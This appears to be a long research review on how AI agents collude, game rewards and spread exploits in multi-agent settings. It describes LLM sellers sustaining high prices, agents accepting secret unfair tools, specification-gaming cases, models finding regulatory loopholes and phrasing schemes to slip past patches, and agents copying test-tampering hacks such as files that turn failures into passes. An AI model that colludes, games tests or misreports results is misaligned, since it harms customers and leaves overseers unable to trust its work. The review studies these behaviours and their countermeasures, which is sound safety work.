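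Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't communicate, and were prompted to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. With a prompt that repeated the importance of profit, their total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. With a prompt that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues have since repeated the finding with GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities instead of prices divided the products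 among themselves.

A high price can last if sellers expect retaliation for undercutting it. With a unit cost of 1, Fish and colleagues' demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.3 per period. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, each earns 33.7. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns 41.2, about 7.5 more. If the other retaliates and both charge the competitive price for just one period, each earns 22.3, about 11.4 less than at the monopoly price. The cut is therefore unprofitable for a seller that expects retaliation and values profit in the next period at more than about two thirds of profit now.

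Fish and colleagues found evidence of this expectation. On average, their agents answered a price cut with a cut of their own, which faded over several periods. When the researchers rewound runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so the prospect of one is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

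### When the high price breaks down

The threat works only if sellers care about the future and can notice a price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and restricted its access to rivals' past prices.

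| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
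| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing different algorithms disrupts collusion entirely. The prices support this less clearly than the wording suggests, because they were 8% above the competitive level, and the paper classes 7% as medium collusion. Keppo and colleagues also consider whether prices settle. Prices didn't settle against a Q-learner, but customers pay more when prices are high, whether or not those prices are stable. Differences in model size didn't protect customers either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

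Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a more competitive market, in which the cheaper seller takes every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. They first paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Calvano's result is therefore not typical of learning algorithms, and Bichler and colleagues note that later studies found it sensitive to details such as how much the agents explore.

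Language-model agents could keep prices high even here, depending on how the seller deployed them. Two agents kept prices high when each saw a full record of past prices and chose one price per period. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In some mixed pairings, one agent held a very high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent then occasionally cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Neither price became stable, but both stayed above cost. The profit motive was the same in each case, so an auditor who read only the prompt and the reward could miss the deployment choices that determine the price.

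All these markets are simulated. The closest field evidence Keppo and colleagues cite is a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

### A secret alliance in Cleanup

When sellers avoid competing on price, their customers pay more. Agents can also cooperate at the expense of other agents. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this in Cleanup, a game in which four players collect apples from an orchard beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river, and above a certain level apples stop growing. On each step a player can move, collect an apple, clean the river, freeze a neighbour for five steps or do nothing. Cleaning helps everyone but earns the cleaner no direct reward.

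The researchers offered one player a tool, either a private message channel or a source of private strategic advice. They told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted. There was no penalty for refusing. The tool didn't change anyone's reward or the rules of the game, so it could help the two allies only through how they used it.

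Zeng and Rudzicz measured the result with an equality score,

E = 1 − Σ_{i,j} |W_i − W_j| / (2n Σ_i W_i),

where W_i is player i's total score and n is the number of players. If all four have the same score, E is 1. If one has everything, E is 0.25. Over 20 games, E ended at 0.937 without a tool, 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the advice. To give a sense of scale, if the two allies had equal scores and so did the two outsiders, an E of 0.67 would mean that the allies held 83% of the total. After the alliance formed, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and freezing others, and their scores levelled off.

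The comparison between the tools is less informative because the channel became available at game 5 and the advice at game 10, so the channel had longer to affect a running total. E measures only how players share the apples, so the fall to 0.670 doesn't show whether the orchard produced fewer apples. These games used four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three random seeds.

In a broader test of whether agents accept such an offer, ten of twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the advice only 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still accepted the channel every time. The eight open-weight models' acceptance rates didn't change. Wording mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused both tools under the original offer but accepted the channel every time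 when a neutral description left out the word "unfair". It had also refused fair tools open to all players, so its first refusal wasn't clear evidence of a concern for fairness.

### A fault in the market or in the reward

An economist might object that none of these rewards was wrong. The pricing agents maximised profit, as their owners wanted. If customers suffer, the market needs better rules, as it would with human sellers. El and Zou themselves compare their result to a market failure.

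Keppo and colleagues reduced the price premium from 22% to 7% by limiting one seller's data, and to 3% by adding three more sellers, without changing what any agent was told to maximise. They connect the first result to a US Justice Department case against RealPage over information sharing among competitors. Changing the objective also worked in the same market, where telling both agents to look only at the present removed the premium entirely.

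The objection is strongest when the agents have different owners. A seller gains nothing by adding its customers' interests to its agent's reward if its rivals don't, so the change has to come from someone with power over all of them, such as a government or a model provider. OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, though they report no comparable limits on training for sales or social media.

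The distinction matters much less in an agent society where a single designer writes both the rules of the market and the rewards, because that designer can penalise a false claim through either. If the designer's stated objective includes the customers, rewards that leave them out are misspecified, even though each reward correctly measures a seller's profit.

### If the objective included the customers

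For Fish and colleagues' market, we can calculate the effect of including customers from the demand formula. The customers' gain below is the standard economic measure, which is the value of their purchases to them minus the price they pay.

| Price | Sellers' total profit | Customers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
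| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |

The monopoly price ranks first when the society is scored on profit alone, but last when the score is the sum of profit and the customers' gain. If each seller's reward were that sum, neither would gain by taking money from customers, and both would do best by selling at cost. This reward is easy to implement in a simulation, but a real shop would make no profit under it and would have to estimate the customers' gain without knowing the formula.

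It is harder to include an audience in the reward when the agent can influence the audience's judgement. The audience in *Moloch's Bargain* already decided the reward, but it could not check the messages it chose between. A better reward would use what buyers think of the watch case after it arrives. El and Zou similarly suggest training on feedback from real users, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

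Wei and colleagues used a more direct method, subtracting 0.3 from the persuader's reward for each misaligned tactic that a judge model found. Such tactics fell by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and whether it had first been trained on honest examples. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of the facts. Persuaders trained with the penalty were also less effective than those trained without it, so a seller facing competition may choose not to use it.

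In Cleanup, the obvious fix is to reward every player for the total number of apples the group collects. Allies then lower their own reward if they freeze an outsider who would have cleaned the river. But the total is the same whether four players share the apples or two take them all, so a designer who cares about equality must also include it in the reward.

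## Loopholes in the world's rules and the scoring code

A reward can include everyone the designer cares about and still go wrong, because agents earn it inside a program. If the program allows a route to the reward that nobody foresaw, agents may learn to take it.

*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, sorts such exploits by the fix they need. Developers need to change what earns points when the reward signal is flawed, and fix the world itself when it has too few constraints.

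### One exploit, two possible repairs

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers used this score as the reward and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there without finishing the race, often on fire, and scored on average 20% more than human players. With the targets laid out differently, the same reward might have produced a normal race, so the researchers would not have found the problem by reading the reward function alone.

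Teams of agents in the combat game StarCraft II show both kinds of fault. Their reward included points for damaging enemies, and some enemies had shields that regrew. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In experiments without the points for damage, the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over the units and fought competently, which raised the reward even though the agents had not learned to fight.

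| Exploit | Repair to the reward | Repair to the world |
|---|---|---|
| A boat circles a lagoon and hits reappearing targets | Pay for finishing the race | Stop targets from reappearing |
| Units let enemy shields regrow and damage them again | Pay only for winning | Stop shields from regrowing |
| Units leave the area and a built-in program fights for them | Penalise leaving | Stop the program from taking over |
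| Players in hide-and-seek run away for ever | Penalise leaving the play area | Put walls around it |

The StarCraft researchers stopped the built-in program from taking over, so *AI Finds A Way* classifies the case as a fault in the world. It notes that if they had used a penalty instead, the case would have counted as a fault in the reward. The hide-and-seek researchers made both kinds of change. The boundary between the categories is fuzzy because the reward and the world define a task together, and a designer can often close a loophole by changing either one.

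### When the scoring code checks the wrong thing

Researchers asked an agent to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The scoring code checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. While a character hallucinates, every monster's symbol changes at random, and when a neighbouring monster happened to look like the Oracle, the code recorded a success. The agent got a recorded success this way in 40% of its attempts. The objective was right and hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the obvious fix is for the code to check which monster is really there.

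Agents can also influence a scorer through what they write. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple scripts needed advanced skills, and the second copied the claims into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the labelling model only the code. (Software tests that accept wrong answers are a similar fault in the scorer.)

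### Hide-and-seek

The best-known exploits in a world with several learning agents come from a hide-and-seek game that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built at OpenAI for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received any reward. After that, every hider gained 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area, but no part of the reward depended directly on boxes or ramps.

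| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter |
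| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Surfing works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator applies that force whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and holds it therefore carries the box along when it moves. The scoring was correct, since a surfing seeker does find the hiders.

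Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. In early versions without boundaries, they ran away endlessly while holding an object in front of them. *AI Finds A Way* reports that running away made the hiders win every time, whereas the technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, describes the behaviour as rare.

### Why competition finds more loopholes

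An agent that learns alone has little reason to keep searching once it has a reliable way to earn its reward. When agents compete, each successful defence lowers the other side's reward and so makes any remaining loophole more valuable. While ramps worked, surfing offered the seekers almost nothing extra. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, a seeker lost 1 point for every step it spent outside the shelter and earned 1 for every step inside, so surfing was worth 2 points a step.

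Competition also creates situations that a lone learner might never reach. Surfing requires a box next to a ramp. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the play area, so the seekers took boxes there.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar states instead of for winning. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it was based on everything they could observe. This supports the claim that competition leads agents to use more of their world, although the comparison measured movement and not the number of exploits. A stronger agent learning alone can also find exploits that others miss. Earlier agents had not discovered the NetHack exploit, and the researchers who reported it suspect that their agent did because a language model's judgement of progress guided its exploration.

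A test that stopped after 200 million games would have missed surfing. A test of the final agents might miss it too, because the fault was still in the simulator but the hiders were by then locking the boxes. The fault wouldn't show up in the rewards either. Baker and colleagues warn that in competitive settings, reward is a poor guide to whether agents are improving or have stopped learning.

### Agents that write their own programs

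A language model that can read the rules of a world doesn't need millions of games to learn them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), each model wrote the agents' behaviour as a Python program, which all ten agents in a game then ran. The model saw the results and revised its program three times.

In one of the two games, Gathering, agents collect apples that regrow after 25 steps, and two hits from a beam remove a rival for a while. The other was a version of Cleanup, the river-and-orchard game, in which cleaning costs 1 point. Firing a penalty beam also costs 1 point, and the target loses 50. The instruction was always to maximise the average agent's reward. Some models saw only that average after each attempt. Others also saw four social measures:

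- Efficiency is the total reward of all the agents per step.
- Equality uses the same formula as Zeng and Rudzicz's score.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents earn points, which is higher when apples last.
- Peace is the average number of agents that the beam has not removed.

In Cleanup, the extra measures raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can have two opposite causes. Pollution stops the apples from growing if there are too few cleaners, but if there are too many, cleaning takes away more reward than it adds. The average reward can be the same in both cases, but too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. Models given these measures wrote programs that assigned more cleaners as pollution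 rose, while those given only the reward tended to fix the cleaners in advance. The size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only three runs and Gemini's results overlapped.

Gallego found no reward hacking in these runs. This is only mildly reassuring, because just 24 runs included revisions and all of them were short. Gallego leaves open whether exploits would appear without prompting. When asked to find exploits in a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 produced five. All five worked because each agent's program received the live simulation, and the safety check blocked dangerous commands but did not stop the program from changing data it was only supposed to read. The most effective exploits raised one agent's reward 59-fold.

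Some of these exploits also raised scores on the social measures. One produced an efficiency of 5.99, more than twice the best average in the ordinary Cleanup runs. The measures had helped models diagnose a badly run orchard, but they did not protect against these exploits because the scorer calculated them from the altered world. Gallego suggests giving programs read-only access, checking the simulation for unauthorised changes, or running the programs separately from it.

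### Regulations as a world to exploit

Written regulations also reward some outcomes and forbid some ways of reaching them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether models trained to score well under such rules would find strategies that obey the text but defeat its purpose. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated regulatory settings. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before someone closed a known loophole. Another 20 have invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those rules into fictional worlds.

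The trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads a regulation, the scoring rules and any patches added so far, then writes a strategy in ordinary language. Its instructions never mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the strategy into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and calculates the score. Strategies that violate a patch earn nothing. The rest earn more if they beat the best score so far and if they rank high among the six strategies in their round. After each round, the system writes patches against the successful exploits. Like the hiders' locks, the patches close known routes and leave the reward for finding new ones.

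One setting concerns airline tickets. The traveller earns 1 point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving, while the airline can suspend the frequent-flyer accounts of customers who break its terms. Suppose a direct ticket to Denver costs $300, but a ticket to a city farther on, with a change of planes in Denver, costs $200. A traveller who buys the second ticket and gets off in Denver earns 150 points instead of 50. The trained model proposed this, along with carrying only hand luggage and comparing fuel surcharges. Liu and colleagues count this single strategy as matching nine of the ten amendments on their list. The model also advised against linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings, which looks more like avoiding detection than complying with the rules.

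The main result is the share of known loopholes that each method found, not the share of a model's behaviour that is exploitative. The table compares the trained model with three methods that used the same number of attempts but no training.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
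| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

For the real regulations, 91% of the trained model's strategies matched a known loophole. Four other trained models found 46% to 52% of the loopholes. But the untrained model found 54% through independent attempts, so training added only about seven percentage points. In the other two groups, training gave no advantage over the best alternative. Some of the real loopholes are well documented, so the model may have remembered them. A model trained only on the real regulations provides better evidence that training taught a general skill. In each of the other groups, its best version found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on that group.

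Since a language model calculates the score, the strategies might exploit the simulator instead of the regulation. Liu and colleagues showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the strategies don't exploit the simulator, but training can reinforce plans that fit the simulator's preferences even if the policy model can't predict those preferences when asked.

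SocioHack trains one model at a time on social rules and does not simulate a full society. The airline doesn't change its prices in response to the strategy, and other travellers don't copy it. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world harm.

### How far the safeguards helped

Models often refused a direct request to hack a system, but almost never refused when the task was to maximise a score. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, it flagged 37% of them as exploitative.

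Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model found. Liu and colleagues also tried changes to the training method in three of the real regulations. Making the model's output less random worked best, cutting the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, or from 21 to 17 if each regulation has ten known loopholes, as the published figures suggest. They did not test human review, formal checks of the rules or monitoring after deployment.

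Patches had a mixed effect. Training continued for 100 rounds in five settings. In the airline setting, the model produced 65 distinct loopholes while 54 patches accumulated. The highest-scoring loopholes mostly came early. But many patches banned a particular form of an exploit and left the mechanism intact, and the model learned to describe the same scheme in language that satisfied the patch.

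### Changing the reward or constraining the world

A designer can close a loophole by constraining the world, which requires identifying the route that agents are taking, or by changing the reward, which requires a scorer that can recognise the wanted or unwanted outcome. The better repair depends on which requirement the designer can meet.

Penalties fail when agents can avoid the event that triggers them. In the airline setting, a traveller whose account is never suspended loses nothing, even if the penalty for suspension is 20 times higher. Penalties can also be too small. Suppose a hider would be out of sight for all 144 scored steps if it left the play area, but visible throughout if it stayed. With a single 10-point penalty for leaving, the hider gains 134 points by leaving and loses 144 by staying. If the 10-point penalty applies on every step instead, the hider does better by staying.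 But no penalty helps if agents can rewrite the data that the scorer reads, as Claude's programs did.

A constraint on the world works however large the reward is, so it suits faults that a designer can describe exactly. If the simulator let agents push themselves only while touching the ground, they could not surf. But a constraint can also block useful behaviour. Stopping agents from moving boxes would prevent surfing too, but they could no longer build shelters. In Gallego's games, agents use their access to the simulation to divide up territory, so cutting off that access would remove good strategies along with the exploits. Read-only access would preserve the good strategies.

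Designers also can't constrain an environment they don't control. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search arranged real electronic parts to produce a steady signal. The winning circuit picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of producing a signal itself. The researchers could hardly have anticipated everything in the laboratory that might affect a circuit, but the scorer sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds. An oscilloscope showed that the signal's frequency kept changing, so a longer measurement would probably have exposed the problem.

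## How exploiting a scorer spreads between agents

The NetHack agent and the hide-and-seek seekers had to find their loopholes themselves. When agents can read each other's work, only one of them has to find a loophole. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily the others then use it, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked). Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and predictions before running it.

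### One faulty test

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which was built to measure cheating. The instructions told every agent not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. Because a correct program fails the faulty test, an agent could pass every test only by breaking these rules. An agent that couldn't complete the task was to write ABORT and explain why.

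The scorer labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. On these problems, it therefore rejected every correct program and accepted only programs that cheated.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 and gave them a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round and the label it had received. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated (133 of 408), even though the record was still empty. A further experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

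Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and teams working on those are more likely to have a cheat in their record. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the cheats, and the effect was still very large. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of cheats rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna (the model in most of the experiments). The older gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without the planted cheat and 86% with it, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

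### Permission and method

The next agent could infer from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed, or learn from it how to cheat. Vaid varied these two influences separately. The counts below come from three experiments with the same model, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
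| Acceptance sentence, no cheat | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat, with no label and no acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat labelled "accepted", no acceptance sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat without a label, plus the acceptance sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat labelled "accepted", plus the acceptance sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The second row is the clearest evidence for permission, because those agents had no cheat to copy. The third row supports method, because the record didn't show that the cheat had succeeded. But it may also reflect permission, since seeing a teammate break a rule could suggest that the team tolerates it. Removing only the labels made little difference, probably because an agent that knows the acceptance rule can work out the labels.

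Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its recorded status. The odds of copying it were 22 times higher when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", had its acceptance reversed or had no label. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was known to be faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which permission can't easily explain.

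Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). An accepted cheat presented as the agent's own earlier attempt was almost as influential as one presented as a teammate's (72 of 84 compared with 84 of 84), so much of the effect doesn't depend on having a teammate.

Vaid leans towards permission as the explanation, and also cites a measurement inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, the model's internal activity scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this adds little support. The table suggests that showing agents a cheat matters at least as much as approving it, and that doing both leads nearly every agent to cheat.

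Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. An agent could break the rule simply by choosing a cheaper supplier, so it had no method to learn. Under weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it learned that another company had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 percentage points for Grok and 41 for Nemotron 3 Super, with no significant change in the other ten models. Telling Gemini 3 Flash that violations carried a small and unlikely fine cut its compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because it treated the fine as a price. Information about other companies or about penalties can therefore change how an agent applies a rule, even when the rule's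 wording stays the same.

The same thing seems to happen when a cheat is accepted. Before anyone has cheated, an agent can assume that success requires following the rule "do not special-case test inputs". Once the record contains code that broke the rule and succeeded, the agent can reasonably conclude that the rule is not enforced and only the visible tests count. One agent explained that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". It was right about how its work was scored (unlike the ExploitGym agents in the next section), which is why one grading error can become a habit. Each agent that acts on this evidence adds another accepted cheat to the record, giving later agents more reason to think the rule doesn't affect who succeeds.

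### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from a single agent through a large society. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no submission labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

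The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem. On the experiment's other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Some of the cheating may also have come from seeing honest work fail. In a separate test, agents cheated 14% of the time when their record showed six honest teammates failing and no cheats or approvals, compared with 0% when the record was empty.

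Agents could also carry the habit to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Clearing the conversation removed most of the effect because the model's weights had never changed.

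Vaid's paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and Vaid has equity in a start-up that builds simulations of companies with many agents. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

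### Exploits learned in training

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started from agents that had learned to cheat through training. They took small open models and trained them in three stages:

1. The models read about 47,000 synthetic documents on reward hacking in coding tests, which named some known exploits and described them as misaligned.
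2. They received ordinary instruction training, on examples filtered to remove mentions of these exploits.
3. They practised on 1,461 hard programming problems with reinforcement learning. The reward was up to 4 points for passing the tests and up to 1 for correctly formatted reasoning, but the submitted code could tamper with the test run.

All four models learned to cheat without being instructed to. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of three known exploits, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. They then used two of the trained models as sources. The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a file that made failed tests appear as passes, while the one based on Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test run before it could record a failure.

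Hu and colleagues showed other models three, five or ten passing submissions from a source model, each for a different problem, and asked them to solve a new one. With Qwen as the source, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 52% of its submissions after three examples and 85% after ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 69% to 77%. Gemma had much less effect as a source, perhaps because its hack, a bare command to stop, looks irrelevant to the task, while Qwen's extra file looks like an ordinary part of the test setup. When they skipped either the documents or the reinforcement learning, hacks hardly spread.

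Hacks also spread through a shared memory in which a source and a clean agent recorded their work and its results over 12 rounds. With the Qwen source, 29% of Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks, compared with 16% for the open model Qwen3-235B. A source could also pass on an exploit by writing plans in plain language instead of code. Every model that implemented these plans produced some hacks, although the rates were mostly lower for the strongest models.

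### When a hack outlives its source

Hu and colleagues next removed the source after the first exchange and let six clean agents learn from each other in turn. Each saw only submissions that had passed the flawed tests. Their theory predicts whether a small share x of hacks among these submissions will grow from one agent to the next:

x_next ≈ R·x, with R = kθ₁/u₀.

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ is the chance that it passes after seeing none. The share of hacks grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five examples and hacks 10% of the time when exactly one of them is hacked. If it passes 25% of its problems when none are hacked, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 2, and hacks spread. If it passes 80%, R is about 0.6, and honest solutions gradually displace the hacks.

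This fits what happened. Across all the problems, correct submissions generally diluted the hacks. On problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no more than half the time, hacks increased along its chains. (Vaid's problems are the extreme case, because no honest program can pass, so the accepted work consists entirely of cheats.)

Agents in Gemini's chains also began adding comments that justified ending the tests early, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked example included such a comment and below 1 when it didn't. A justification seems to work much like Vaid's acceptance label, although later hacks also looked more like normal code in other ways.

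### Rewarding the cheat with more work

A hack can affect an agent that never copies it. Hu and colleagues tested orchestrators, agents that assign each task to one of several others. Each orchestrator chose between a source, which used the hack, and three clean coders, based on their past submissions, pass rates, size and cost. Several orchestrators chose the source more often than a clean version of the same model in the same position. This also happened when they weren't shown size and cost.

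The orchestrators were trying to get correct solutions, but the flawed tests had inflated the source's pass rate. Giving the source more tasks also lets other agents learn from more of its code. A scoring error therefore changes both how agents behave and which agents get the work, much as the payment rules did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

In another test, an agent combined four candidate solutions into a final answer. When the source's hack was the only candidate that passed, Opus 4.7's final answer was a hack 23% of the time with the Qwen source and 43% with the Gemma source. When a clean coder's solution also passed, the rate was close to zero for every model. As in the chains, agents mostly spread an exploit when they had no working honest alternative.

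### Why the studies rank models differently

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues found almost the reverse: Opus 4.7 was among the models most likely to copy, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied.

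| | Vaid | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against cheating | In every agent's instructions | Not in the copying agent's instructions |
| Can an honest program pass? | No | Yes, if the agent can solve the problem |
| What counts | Fitting code to visible tests or changing the test file | Three known ways of tampering with the test run |
| Claude models | Opus 5.5: 0% | Opus 4.7: 52–85%; Opus 5: 15–17% |
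| OpenAI models | gpt-5.6-luna: 96%; gpt-5.6-terra: 58% | GPT-5.5: under 1% |

The two studies tested copying in different models, and Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so part of the difference may come from progress between versions. The studies also define cheating differently. Vaid counts a program that special-cases one test input as cheating, but Hu and colleagues don't, so a model could do badly in one study and well in the other while behaving the same way.

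GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on measuring only its first attempt. When that attempt failed and the model could revise its code, it hacked in 15% of cases after three examples from the Qwen source and 25% after ten. Hu and colleagues caution that a model's rate can be low because it is unable to carry out an exploit rather than unwilling. Vaid considers inability unlikely for Opus 5.5 because it identified the fault every time.

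Earlier results depend just as much on the task. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the problems with a single faulty test in one set and 2.9% in another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted self-spreading ideas among coding agents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy but took up a campaign for whales. A ranking from one such test is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for a different society of agents.

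### Warnings and reviewers

Honest agents in Vaid's teams could warn the others by naming the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. But to work well, a warning had to come before the cheat was approved. After the same message, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if the record marked it as accepted. The warning's location also mattered, as an honest agent's ABORT note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect.

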